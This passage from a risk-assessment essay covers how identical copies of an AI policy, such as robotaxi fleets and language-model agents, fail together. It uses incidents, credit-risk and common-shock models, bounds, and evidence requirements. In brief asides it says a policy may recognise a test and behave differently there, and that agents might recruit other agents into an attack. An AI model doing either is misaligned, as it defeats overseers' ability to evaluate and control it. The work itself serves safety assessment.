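Official findings have not settled the question. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause by late July. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that a Wuhan transport official had promised in April that the authorities would publish their conclusions, and that Baidu still had not disclosed details in early September. Without those details, the stoppage is good evidence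 that one operator's robotaxis can fail together, but weak evidence about the policy. Neither account of the cause involves a policy that spent a formal allowance.

After Baidu's outage, China stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles in April, which also prevented Baidu's rivals from adding robotaxis, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Permits resumed gradually after an industrywide review ended in late June. Baidu's service in Wuhan did not return until August, and then only in parts of the city. A hundred isolated breakdowns over several months would probably not have led to a national freeze.

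Still, a single severe failure can provoke regulators. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations.

### When failing together does less harm

Some harms are complete after the first failure. Suppose every copy knows the same trade secret and a failure means leaking it. One leak does all the damage, so h(k) is the same for every k ≥ 1, and the harm per failure falls as 1/k. The independent fleet leaks the secret on about 63% of days until someone intervenes. The fleet whose failures all come from one bad state has a leak on one day in 10,000, so an operator should much prefer that fleet.

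Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, analyses a similar contrast for AI agents that work in stages. An agent might first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack, and its run counts as a failure if either stage is wrong. Li proves that positive dependence between the stages helps by this criterion, although it would hurt a redundant system, which fails only if every component does. For two events A and B, the reason is the identity

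P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose two copies each fail with probability 0.0001. If those probabilities stay fixed, any increase in the chance that both copies fail lowers the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. If the task needs both copies, moving from independent failures to fully shared ones therefore cuts the chance that the task fails from about 0.0002 to 0.0001. If one copy is only a backup for the other, the same change makes task failure far more likely, as in the earlier example.

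In Li's experiments, the bound tightened by less than half. On a two-stage task with six language models, auditing both stages together gave a bound 13.7% tighter than one that ignores dependence, provided the audit sample was large enough. Combining separate certificates for each stage with a limit on their overlap improved the bound by 0.6% on average. Li did not test the redundant system experimentally.

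Most fleets fit neither criterion exactly. A city can cope with a few stopped cars but not with thousands, so the answer depends on how many failures it can cope with. In the running example, if failures are independent, six or more copies fail on about one day in 1,700, which is more often than the bad state occurs. Seven or more fail on about one day in 12,000, which is less often. The fleet that fails all at once therefore has fewer harmful days if serious harm begins at six failures or fewer, and the independent fleet has fewer if it begins at seven or more.

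A shared failure may also be easier to repair permanently, mostly because the copies share a policy. A Waymo manager told the supervisors that after the blackout, the company changed its system so that it can notify cars of a regional outage, and the cars then don't need remote assistance at dark traffic lights. One update can also fix a policy that mishandles a worn sensor, and the operator would discover that weakness after a single car had failed. If a fleet fails only in a rare shared condition, the operator first learns of the weakness when all the cars stop.

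Large failures attract more attention, and the one in Wuhan led to a review of the whole industry. But a lasting repair depends on knowing the cause, and it may fix only that cause. On 4 July 2026, months after Waymo's changes, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and had to be towed.

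Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, give a more general defence of *algorithmic monoculture*, the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. Critics compare it to planting a single crop that one disease could wipe out. In hiring, they fear that the algorithm will reject the same candidates at every firm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people remain without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. Once one firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up can be the top candidate at the next. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the common objections to monoculture fail and that others have some force but are not decisive.

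Their reply about jobs does not carry over to a fleet. A fixed number of jobs determines how many candidates lose out every time, whereas a per-copy bound limits failures only on average, so it allows none on most days and 10,000 on one. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a case closer to a fleet, in which each firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. A shared algorithm then does make a candidate more likely to get no job at all. They set this case aside because it assumes there are more jobs when firms use different algorithms. That objection does not apply to cars, because nothing keeps the number that fail each day constant.

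Other parts of their argument do apply. They suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm determines outcomes, and an assessor likewise has less work auditing one policy than ten. They also point out that the informational case for diversity depends on the single algorithm being only about as good as each alternative.

That assumption matters for fleets, because splitting a budget among several policies may make each one worse. Suppose ten policies each run 1,000 cars, and each policy fails in all its cars on two days in 10,000, never on the same day as another. Expected failures rise from 1 to 2 a day. But if staff clear ten cars a minute, the expected wait falls from 500 to 100 vehicle-minutes a day, because at most 1,000 cars stop at once. Ten policies are better if waiting causes most of the harm, and worse if the failures themselves do, such as through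 collisions.

### Sketch harm against the number that fail

An assessor can settle most of these questions with a rough curve of h(k), ideally one for each important shared condition in the audit, since a stopped car may do more harm in an earthquake than on an ordinary evening. Operating records should give a reasonable value for h(1). The assessor can then list what the failed copies would compete for, such as remote staff, tow trucks, hotline operators and road space, and estimate how much of each is available. Harm is roughly k · h(1) while there are enough of these resources for all the failed copies. When failures arrive faster than staff can clear them, harm also includes the time spent waiting in the queue, which is about k²/(2s) vehicle-minutes if they all arrive at once.

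Then look for a time limit after which a failure becomes much harder to reverse. If a stopped copy can wait B minutes and staff clear s copies a minute, the limit becomes a threshold in the number of failures:

k* = sB.

A battery can set such a limit. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling Waymo cars ran out of charge in the traffic jam of 4 July and blocked traffic for hours. Suppose each stopped car in the example has 60 minutes of charge left. Remote staff can then rescue 10 × 60 = 600 cars. The others need a tow truck, and from the 60th minute tow trucks remove one car a minute.

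| Cars that stop at once | Total wait (vehicle-minutes) | Wait per car (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 505 | 5 |
| 600 | 18,030 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 122,230 | 122 |
| 10,000 | about 44.8 million | about 4,480 |

Without the battery limit, the average wait when 1,000 cars stop would be 50 minutes instead of 122. If all 10,000 stop, the average wait is about three days. Because this fleet has one expected failure a day, the last column also gives the expected vehicle-minutes of waiting per day if failures always come in groups of the size shown in that row.

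The curve may flatten as well. Once one car has closed a narrow street, a second car behind it adds little. The assessor should therefore calculate h(k)/k at several values of k, including any threshold and the whole fleet, and find the highest value. Since h(k) can never exceed k times that maximum,

E[h(K)] ≤ nδ · max_k h(k)/k.

If harm per failure is highest at k = 1, failing together causes no more expected harm than the same number of isolated failures. If it is highest at a larger k, the assessor needs to know how likely groups of about that size are to fail together. This size can be smaller than the whole fleet if the harm curve flattens early.

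Beyond some thresholds, recovery may be impossible, for example if the failed copies controlled a power grid and the operators had no other way to restart it. Any estimate of the harm above k* would then be largely guesswork, and a low average harm would be little reassurance. It makes more sense to record k* and limit the probability that that many copies fail together.

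## Calculate how many copies fail at once

Once an assessor has found k*, the number of simultaneous failures beyond which recovery becomes much harder, they need to calculate how likely that many failures are. The per-copy bound limits only the average failure probability over all days, so the calculation starts from the failure probability on each kind of day.

Let p(z) be the probability that a copy fails on a day when the shared conditions are in state z:

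p(z) = P(X_i = 1 | Z = z).

For now, take this probability to be the same for every copy. If each copy uses its whole allowance, the average E[p(Z)] is δ. Suppose also that once Z is fixed, copies fail independently, because only private conditions then decide which of them fail. On a day in state z, K is binomial with n trials and probability p(z). Averaging over the states gives

P(K ≥ k) = E[ Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(n, j) · p(Z)^j · (1 − p(Z))^(n−j) ],

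where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of n.

Take the fleet of 10,000 cars in one city, and suppose that a blackout occurs on 2 days in 10,000. With 30% of the cars at traffic lights, as before, a blackout stops each car with probability 0.3. On every other day, each car fails with probability 0.00004. The average is

0.0002 × 0.3 + 0.9998 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.0001,

so the fleet just meets its bound. On an ordinary day the expected number of failures is 0.4, and the chance of ten or more is about 2 in 100 billion. On a blackout day the expected number is 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 46. The chance of at least 1,000 failures is therefore almost exactly the chance of a blackout, 0.0002.

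The binomial spread hardly matters in this example, and the same is true of most large fleets. The share of copies that fail on a given day is close to p(Z), so

P(K ≥ k) ≈ P(p(Z) ≥ k/n),

unless k/n is very close to a value that p(Z) often takes. At k = 3,000, for instance, only about half of all blackouts reach the threshold. The hard part of the work is to estimate how often p(Z) is large.

The same quantity determines the pairwise correlation. Given Z, two copies both fail with probability p(Z)², so P(X_i = X_j = 1) = E[p(Z)²]. Subtracting δ² gives the covariance, which is the variance of p(Z). Each failure indicator has variance δ(1 − δ). Hence

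ρ = Var(p(Z)) / (δ(1 − δ)).

In the blackout example, ρ is about 0.18. If p(Z) never varies, ρ is 0. If p(Z) is always 0 or 1, ρ is 1. The variance of the number of failures follows from ρ:

Var(K) = nδ(1 − δ) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

In a large fleet, even a tiny correlation between failures greatly increases the variance of K, the number of copies that fail. With n = 10,000 copies and ρ = 0.001, the variance is 11 times what it would be if the copies failed independently.

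The formulas are valid only if two conditions hold. First, Z must include every circumstance that copies share, or the failures will still be correlated after Z is fixed. Second, copies must not cause each other's failures. Robotaxis that block other robotaxis violate the second condition, as do agents that recruit other agents into an attack. In such cases, the formulas give at best the size of the initial failure, and the assessor has to model the spread separately.

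### Independence and common shocks

The simplest model sets p(Z) = δ in every state, so the copies fail independently. In the running example, the chance of at least 1,000 failures is then about 1 in 10^2,590. A safety case should not use a number like that, because it is correct only if no shared condition can affect the fleet, and an assessor can never be anywhere near certain enough of that. The independent model is still a useful baseline for small numbers of failures.

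The common-shock model adds one event that hits everyone. With probability q a shock occurs and all copies fail. On other days each copy fails independently with probability α. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this model for a pool of language models that answer the same question, with the shock being a question that defeats them all. For a fleet, the formulas are

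δ = q + (1 − q)α,

ρ = [q + (1 − q)α² − δ²] / [δ(1 − δ)],

P(K ≥ k) = q + (1 − q) · P(B ≥ k),

where B is binomial with n trials and probability α.

Engineers who assess nuclear plants use a simple form of this model, the *beta-factor model*. Common causes are the main reason a plant's redundant components are all out of action at once. The model attributes a share β of each component's failure rate to common causes and the remaining 1 − β to independent faults. The safety standard IEC 61508 suggests the same approach. For a fleet, q = βδ, and when δ is small, ρ is almost exactly β.

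With β = 0.1, the 10,000 copies have a 0.00001 chance of all failing together on a given day, which is about once in 274 years. They also have about 0.9 independent failures a day. The chance of at least ten failures in a day is about 0.00001, and so is the chance of 10,000, because in this model many copies fail at once only when all of them do.

An all-or-nothing shock suits a pair of redundant pumps better than a fleet of cars. A fleet needs several kinds of shock, each with its own reach, and the audit of conditions already supplies them. If condition c occurs somewhere in the fleet with probability f_c per day and makes N_c copies fail, and two conditions rarely coincide, then

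P(K ≥ k) ≈ Σ_c f_c · P(N_c ≥ k),

plus the chance that k independent failures occur on one day. In the audited fleet of 1,000 cars in each of ten cities, a blackout stops 1,000 cars with probability 0.0004 a day, and a flood stops 200 with probability 0.0025. The chance of at least 200 failures is therefore 0.0029 a day, about one day in 345. The chance of at least 201 is only 0.0004, one day in 2,500. More than 1,000 failures would take two events on the same day.

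The sum shows which condition dominates at each size. The model's main weakness is that the sum omits any shared condition missing from the audit, and a single omission can matter more than every listed condition at the largest values of k.

### Shared conditions that vary by degree

A blackout either happens or doesn't, but rain, traffic density and the difference between today's roads and those in the training data all vary by degree. Banks have a similar problem, because the economy affects all their borrowers and can be anywhere from good to terrible. *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002) calculates how many loans default together under such conditions. In its model, a borrower defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the loan falls due. Borrowers' asset values are correlated because they partly follow a common factor, such as the state of the economy.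 The Basel II international rules on bank capital use this model, according to Open Risk Manual's *Vasicek Distribution*.

For a fleet, replace the asset value with a score S_i that is low when copy i has a difficult day:

S_i = √r · Y + √(1 − r) · ε_i.

Y is the common factor, corresponding to Z, and ε_i is specific to copy i. Y and the ε_i are independent standard normal variables. Any two scores have correlation r, called the *latent correlation* because nobody observes the scores directly. A copy fails if its score is below c. Each copy has failure probability δ when c = Φ⁻¹(δ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For δ = 0.0001, c is about −3.72.

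If the common factor takes the value y, a copy fails when its private part is low enough, which has probability

p(y) = Φ( (c − √r · y) / √(1 − r) ).

Y falls below −3 about once in two years. On a day when y = −3, each copy fails with probability 0.0039 if r = 0.2, so about 39 of the 10,000 fail. If r = 0.5, about 119 fail.

In a large fleet, the share of copies that fail is close to p(Y). It exceeds x when Y is below the value at which p(y) = x. Solving for that value gives

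P(K/n > x) ≈ Φ( (c − √(1 − r) · Φ⁻¹(x)) / √r ).

For the chance that more than 10% of the fleet fails, x = 0.1 and Φ⁻¹(x) is about −1.28.

- At r = 0.2, Y has to fall below −5.75. The probability is about 4 in a billion per day, or once in more than 600,000 years.
- At r = 0.5, Y has to fall below −3.98. The probability is about 3.5 in 100,000 per day, or once in about 80 years.

The per-copy failure probability is the same in both cases, so the higher latent correlation alone makes a large failure about 8,000 times as likely. An assessor who is unsure whether r is 0.2 or 0.5 is therefore very unsure how likely a large failure is. Fleet size matters much less. Vasicek's correction for n equal loans replaces r with r + (1 − r)/n, which for 10,000 copies changes 0.2 to 0.20008.

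The distribution is also much more skewed than a normal one. In Vasicek's example of a large portfolio, each loan defaults with probability 1% and the latent correlation is 0.4. To cover all but the worst 0.1% of outcomes, the lender needs enough capital for losses 11.0 standard deviations above the mean. If losses were normally distributed, 3.1 would be enough. An operator who sized a rescue team from the average and standard deviation of daily failures, as if K were normal, would similarly underestimate how many copies can fail on the worst days.

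### Latent correlation is not failure correlation

The latent correlation r and the pairwise correlation ρ are different numbers. Vasicek's formula for the variance of the loss connects them. Let Φ₂(c, c; r) be the probability that two standard normal scores with correlation r are both below c. Then

ρ = [Φ₂(c, c; r) − δ²] / [δ(1 − δ)].

For rare failures, ρ is far smaller than the latent correlation r. At δ = 0.0001, r = 0.2 gives a ρ of about 0.0013, and r = 0.5 gives about 0.023. A ρ of 0.1 requires an r of about 0.70.

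Confusing ρ with r can make the estimated risk far too low. Suppose an assessor correctly finds ρ = 0.1 but enters it into the tail formula as r. The formula then gives a chance of about 1 in 10^15 that more than 10% of the fleet fails. With the correct r of 0.70, the chance is about 0.00016, more than 100 billion times as high. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis of language models, which made the Gaussian model's prediction look 32 times too low when it was about 2.5 times too low.

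### The highest possible chance of k failures

All the models so far make some assumption about how failures depend on each other. An upper limit on the tail requires none. On days with at least k failures, K is at least k, and on all other days it is at least 0. The average number of failures is therefore at least k times the share of days with k or more:

nδ ≥ E[K] ≥ k · P(K ≥ k).

Dividing by k gives

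P(K ≥ k) ≤ nδ/k.

This limit follows from Markov's inequality. In the running example nδ = 1, so the chance of at least k failures is at most 1/k. The limit is weak for small k: it allows five or more failures on one day in five, while independent copies would have that many on about one day in 270. The limit is 0.001 for k = 1,000 and 0.0001, which equals δ, for k = 10,000.

No tighter limit follows from n and δ alone, because some fleets reach this one. Suppose that each day there is a 0.001 chance that exactly 1,000 randomly chosen copies fail, and otherwise none do. A given copy is among the 1,000 with probability 0.1, so it fails with probability 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The per-copy bound holds, and the chance of 1,000 failures equals the limit of 0.001. The same construction works for any k that is at least nδ. With probability nδ/k, exactly k randomly chosen copies fail, and otherwise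 none do.

Under perfect correlation, where all copies fail together or none do, at least 1,000 copies fail with probability 0.0001. This is ten times as likely in the fleet where only a tenth of the copies fail at once. With the average number of failures fixed, a fleet that fails 10,000 copies at a time must do so less often. If serious harm begins at k failures, the worst fleet with a given average is one where exactly k copies fail whenever any do, because larger groups would have to fail less often.

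The Gaussian model has the same property in a milder form. As r rises from 0.5, the chance that more than 10% of the copies fail grows to 0.00024 at about r = 0.88, then falls to 0.0001 as r approaches 1. This chance stays well below the limit of 0.001 at every latent correlation.

Real fleets can come close to the limit. Suppose that 1,000 cars drive in each of ten cities, and that they fail only in blackouts, which stop every car in the city. If each city has a blackout on one day in 10,000, and no two cities have one on the same day, the probability that exactly 1,000 cars fail on a given day is 0.001. The failing cars don't have to be chosen at random, as long as blackouts are equally likely in every city.

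Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, prove a more general result for loans that default. If failures are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probabilities stay the same when copies swap places, K can have any distribution on the numbers 0 to n with mean nδ. They prove this by drawing a number k from the chosen distribution and having k copies, picked at random, fail. Each copy then fails with probability E[K]/n, which is δ.

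Fontana and colleagues also find the building blocks of all these distributions. Each block puts its probability on at most two values. For values a below nδ and b above it, the probabilities have to be

P(K = a) = (b − nδ)/(b − a) and P(K = b) = (nδ − a)/(b − a).

Every distribution with the right mean is a weighted average of such blocks. If nδ is a whole number, one more block puts all its probability on exactly nδ failures. A weighted average's tail probability can't exceed the highest tail probability among its blocks, so for any k, a single block gives the worst case. For k above nδ, that block has a = 0 and b = k, and its probability of k failures is nδ/k.

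The conditional model p(Z) can't produce some of these distributions. If copies are independent once Z is fixed, the number of failures always varies a little, so no state can make exactly 1,000 of 10,000 copies fail every time. But the model can come close to the limit of 0.001. If each copy fails with probability 0.11 in a bad state that occurs with probability 0.00091, about 1,100 copies fail in that state, give or take 31, and at least 1,000 fail almost every time. The chance of at least 1,000 failures is then about 0.0009, so independence given Z provides little protection by itself.

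### Two fleets with the same correlation

An assessor might hope that measuring the pairwise correlation ρ as well as δ would settle the tail. It doesn't, as two of the fleets above make clear. In the first fleet, exactly 1,000 random copies fail with probability 0.001. Two given copies are both among them with probability (1,000 × 999)/(10,000 × 9,999), so

P(X_i = X_j = 1) = 0.001 × 0.00999 ≈ 0.00001.

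Subtracting δ² from the probability that two copies both fail, then dividing by δ(1 − δ), gives ρ ≈ 0.1. In the beta-factor fleet, all copies fail together with probability 0.00001, and otherwise each copy fails independently with probability 0.00009. This fleet also has a ρ of about 0.1, as does a Gaussian fleet with latent correlation 0.70. All three fleets have a δ of almost exactly 0.0001.

| Daily chance that at least this many copies fail | 1,000 random copies at a time | Gaussian, r = 0.70 | Common shock, β = 0.1 | Limit nδ/k |
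|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00016 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 0 | about 4 in a trillion | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

The first fleet is a hundred times as likely as the common-shock fleet to have 1,000 failures. But all the copies in the common-shock fleet fail together about once in 274 years, which can't happen in the first fleet. Testing the copies only in pairs would give practically the same results for all three fleets, however many pairs were tested.

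Chen proves the general statement with an example of three language models, which also applies to three copies of one policy. Each copy fails with probability 1/2, and each pair fails together with probability 1/4, as it would if the copies were independent. These probabilities can arise in at least two ways.

- With probability 3/4, exactly two copies fail, chosen at random, and otherwise none fail. The chance that all three fail is 0.
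- With probability 1/4 all three copies fail, and otherwise exactly one fails, chosen at random. The chance that all three fail is 1/4.

Three independent copies would all fail with probability 1/8. No statistic calculated from single copies and pairs can distinguish these cases. Chen extends the example to any larger number of copies by adding ones that fail independently of the first three.

For more than two exchangeable copies, δ and ρ don't determine the distribution of K because there are too few equations. The distribution for n copies has n + 1 unknown probabilities, which must satisfy three equations so that they add up to 1 and give the right δ and ρ. This determines all the probabilities for two copies, but leaves one free for three copies and 9,998 free for 10,000. As Chen acknowledges, mathematicians have long known that the joint behavior of pairs doesn't determine that of larger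 groups.

Fontana and colleagues considered a portfolio of 100 loans that each default with probability 1.7%. They calculated the possible values of its 99% quantile, the smallest number of defaults that the portfolio stays at or below with a probability of at least 99%. If only the default probability is fixed, the quantile can be anything from 1 to 100. If the pairwise correlation is also fixed, it can still range from 2 to 55 at a correlation of 1/6, and from 1 to 93 at a correlation of 1/2. A standard model in which p(Z) varies smoothly gives 29 at a correlation of 1/6 and 57 at 1/2, but its output doesn't show that the data allow such different answers.

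Knowing ρ does rule out some tails. The argument behind the limit nδ/k also works with squares, because K² is at least k² on any day with k or more failures:

P(K ≥ k) ≤ E[K²]/k², where E[K²] = nδ + n(n − 1) · [δ² + ρδ(1 − δ)].

In the running example with ρ = 0.1, E[K²] is about 1,000. The new limit on the probability that all 10,000 copies fail is 0.00001, a tenth of δ, and the common-shock fleet reaches it. At k = 1,000, the limit is about 0.001, the same as without knowing ρ. Roughly, knowing ρ tightens the limit only for groups larger than nρ.

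### Why a Gaussian model misses total failure

The Gaussian model can greatly understate the chance that every copy fails. In the table, it has the same δ and ρ as the common-shock fleet, but its chance of total failure is more than a million times lower. Chen proves that this factor grows without limit as copies are added.

In the common-shock model, the chance that all n copies fail is q + (1 − q)αⁿ, which falls toward q as n grows. In the Gaussian model, the chance is E[p(Y)ⁿ]. As long as r is below 1, p(y) is below 1 for every y, because a copy's private part can keep it from failing however bad the common factor is. With 10,000 copies, p(y)ⁿ is therefore almost zero unless p(y) is extremely close to 1. As n grows, the common factor has to be more extreme for all of them to fail, so the average falls to zero.

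For two copies, the models agree exactly because the assessor chose r to match the failure rate of pairs. Chen proved that the ratio between their predictions starts at 1 and tends to infinity as the number of copies grows. Tests on pools of up to 67 different language models also showed a modest gap that widened with the size of the pool.

Chen's simulations suggest that switching to a model with stronger dependence in extreme conditions would not fix the problem. When the simulated failures followed one such model, the Clayton copula, the Gaussian prediction was too low by a factor of about four for 53 models. When the simulations included a rare event that made every model fail, the factor exceeded 10 million. The exact factors depend on how one fits the Gaussian model, but the contrast supports Chen's diagnosis that it fails badly because it has no single event, with a probability of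 its own, that hits every model. Such events are common in fleets of identical software. A bad date calculation, for example, makes all the copies fail together, regardless of the random factors that affect each copy separately.

The risk allowance δ makes this more serious. In a Gaussian fleet with r = 0.2, the probability of more than 1,000 failures is 4 in a billion. If a tenth of the allowance goes to a single event that stops every copy, and the rest of the model stays nearly unchanged, that probability rises to at least 1 in 100,000, the probability of the event itself. This is more than 2,000 times higher, although δ is the same.

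### Choose a model

The choice depends mainly on the shared conditions in the audit. If they are distinct events with a known reach, such as blackouts and map-server outages, use common shocks, one for each condition. If the audit finds gradual influences that make many copies slightly worse at the same time, the Gaussian model is more natural. Most fleets have both, so a combined model will usually fit better:

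P(K ≥ k) ≈ q + (1 − q) · G(k),

where q is the probability of an event that stops at least k copies and G(k) is the Gaussian tail for the remaining days. The assessor has to lower the δ in the Gaussian part so that the whole model still matches the per-copy figure.

Vasicek offers some evidence for the Gaussian model. In a simulation of a real bank portfolio, with 479 loans of unequal size and 14 common factors, the one-factor formula fitted the tail of the losses reasonably well. This suggests that one factor can often replace many. Unless the simulation included a sudden event that hits every borrower, it didn't test how well the formula handles one.

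More data on single copies and pairs won't reveal a wrong choice of joint distribution. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives an example with three components that each succeed with probability 0.6. A one-factor Gaussian model fitted to the single and pairwise success rates gives a 39% chance that all three succeed. Another joint distribution with exactly the same rates gives 33%. Suppose the second distribution is the true one and an operator calculates a lower confidence limit from the Gaussian model. With a small sample, the limit may well lie below 33% and so be valid. As the sample grows, the margin for sampling error shrinks, the limit rises towards 39%, and the probability that it is valid falls to zero.

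It therefore makes sense to calculate the tail with several models and compare each result with the limit nδ/k. In the battery example, the operator could rescue 600 cars remotely before the rest needed a tow. For 600 cars, the limit is 1/600 per day, so 600 or more cars could stop together as often as once in 600 days without any car exceeding its bound. Under perfect correlation this would happen about once in 27 years, and under independence practically never. If the operator can accept once in 600 days, the choice of model doesn't matter. If not, the operator needs evidence about how often p(Z) reaches 600/10,000, or 6%, which δ and ρ don't provide. The most direct way to get it is to count how many copies fail together in each important shared condition.

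## Measure how strongly copies fail together

A fleet's operating records can cover many copy-days and still contain little evidence about joint failures. Ten thousand copies that run for one day produce 10,000 copy-days of experience but only one draw of the shared conditions Z, because every copy faces the same state of Z. If there was no blackout that day, the records give no information about how many copies a blackout would stop.

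The pairwise correlation ρ determines how much this reduces the value of the data. Dividing the formula for Var(K) by n² gives the variance of the share of copies that fail in a day:

Var(K/n) = [δ(1 − δ)/n] · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For independent copies, only the first bracket would remain. Survey statisticians call the second bracket the *design effect*. They face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, who tend to give similar answers. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent copies that would give an equally precise estimate of the average failure rate:

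n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

At ρ = 0.1, the design effect for 10,000 copies is about 1,001, so they provide about as much information as ten independent copies. A hundred copies provide about as much as nine independent copies, and no number of copies can provide more than 1/ρ, or ten, would. Suppose the operator wants to estimate δ = 0.0001 with a standard error of 10% of δ. This takes 100 days of records if the copies are independent, but about 100,000 days, or 274 years, at ρ = 0.1.

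The records may not show this problem. In the common-shock fleet with β = 0.1, all copies fail together with probability 0.00001 a day and otherwise fail independently. After 100 days, the fleet has probably had about 90 single failures and no joint failures. The operator would estimate a failure rate of 0.00009 and a ρ of about zero, and wrongly conclude that the copies fail independently.

### How long a clean record has to be

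Let q be the daily probability that the whole fleet fails. If the days are independent and q stays the same, the chance of D days without such a failure is (1 − q)^D. To show with 95% confidence that q is below 0.0001, the operator needs a clean record so long that a fleet with q = 0.0001 would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

D ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956.

That is about 30,000 days, or 82 years. The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger fleet doesn't shorten the wait. After one clean year, the operator can claim only that fleet-wide failures happen on fewer than about one day in 122. If one fleet-wide failure occurs during that time, the requirement rises to about 47,000 days. A new version of the policy restarts the count, unless the operator can show the change doesn't affect how copies behave in shared conditions.

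Operating in several cities provides more data on failures caused by local conditions. If blackouts are independent across ten cities, each day provides ten independent observations, so about 3,000 days, or eight years, without a citywide failure in any of them would show that the daily probability of one in any given city is below 0.0001. This assumes that the cities are equally exposed. Adding cities gives no extra information about conditions that reach all of them, such as a faulty map update.

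A proof that δ is at most 0.0001 would establish the limit on total failure without waiting for clean days. But for 1,000 simultaneous failures, the proof would give only the weaker limit nδ/k = 0.001. Lowering that limit to 0.0001 would again take 30,000 clean days or a different kind of evidence.

### What simulations and drills can add

Joint failures take a long time to observe mostly because the shared conditions that cause them are rare. An assessor can avoid this wait by separately estimating how often each condition occurs and how many copies fail when it does. Archives that predate the fleet can supply the frequency, while simulations and drills can show how many copies fail.

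Suppose the power company's archive lists three citywide blackouts in 41 years. The estimated frequency is 0.0002 a day, with a 95% interval of about 0.00004 to 0.0006. The assessor then simulates a blackout for 100 cars, and 30 of them stop. If the cars fail independently once the blackout has begun, the probability that a car fails in a blackout is between 21% and 40%, or about 2,100 to 4,000 cars in a fleet of 10,000. The test takes days instead of centuries, and the blackout frequency is now less certain than the failure probability.

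The same sampling problem arises within the test, however. Blackouts differ in timing, extent and weather, and 100 cars in one simulated blackout sample only one set of conditions. If failures within a simulated blackout have a correlation of 0.1, those 100 cars are equivalent to about nine independent trials. Ten cars in each of ten different blackouts are equivalent to about 53, and one car in each of 100 blackouts is equivalent to 100.

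Testing one car per blackout gives the best estimate of the average failure rate but doesn't show how much the rate varies between blackouts. If half of all blackouts stop 60% of the cars and the other half stop none, the measured failure rate is 30%, the same as if every blackout stopped 30%. A fleet's assessor needs to know this variation, so it's better to test a group of copies in each of many scenarios. The groups should be larger than two, because results from pairs don't determine how often many copies fail together.

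Simulations and drills also depend on assumptions that the results can't confirm:

- The audit has listed the conditions that matter. No blackout test would reveal a policy that fails on certain lottery digits.
- The simulated condition includes the side effects of the real one, such as an overloaded mobile network and streets full of other stopped cars.
- Copies behave in the test as they do in service. This may be false if the policy can recognize a test.
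- The condition will occur about as often in future as it did in the archive.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a related measurement that could show whether an AI model that checks code shares the weaknesses of the model that wrote it. A tester plants known flaws in code, then compares how often the checker misses the writer's flaws with how often it misses flaws planted independently. If the ratio of the first rate to the second is above 1, the two models tend to fail on the same cases.

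The idea comes from Eckhardt and Lee, who explained mathematically why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Let b(x) be the probability that the writer makes a mistake in situation x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses it. If the two are independent within each situation, the probability that a flaw gets through is

E[b(X) · t(X)] = E[b(X)] · E[t(X)] + Cov(b(X), t(X)).

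The covariance is positive if the same situations are hard for both. For two copies of one policy, b and t are the same function p(Z), so the covariance is the variance of p(Z), which determines ρ. Ghanem treats correlated failure across models that write, defend and attack software as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured it directly across all three roles.

### Two instances of one model

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, an unreviewed preprint, reports the closest published experiment to a test of identical copies. Two AI agents worked on the same mission, the first handing its result to the second. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as adding up orders, applying a refund policy, checking transaction limits, screening names against a watchlist and including a required disclaimer. Ordinary code, not another AI model, scored an agent as failing if it broke any firm rule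 of the task.

The first agent always ran Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or Gemma 3, from a different vendor. Each of the three combinations completed 6,000 missions. The researchers registered their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance.

| Second agent | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, as a share of missions on which either failed | φ | Odds ratio |
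|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 90% | 0.92 | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 39% | 51% | 74% | 0.75 | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 38% | 37% | 79% | 0.82 | 107 |

The coefficient φ is the correlation between two 0/1 outcomes, which is the same as ρ for two copies. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. When both agents used the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions and both failed on 2,177 of those (90.0%), and φ was 0.916. Both failed on 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

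Using a different model lowered the association on every measure. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference. The odds ratio was slightly lower, but the difference was within the range of chance. The researchers had predicted a drop at both steps and reported that the second prediction failed. They tried only one replacement from each vendor, so this doesn't show whether buying from several vendors helps in general.

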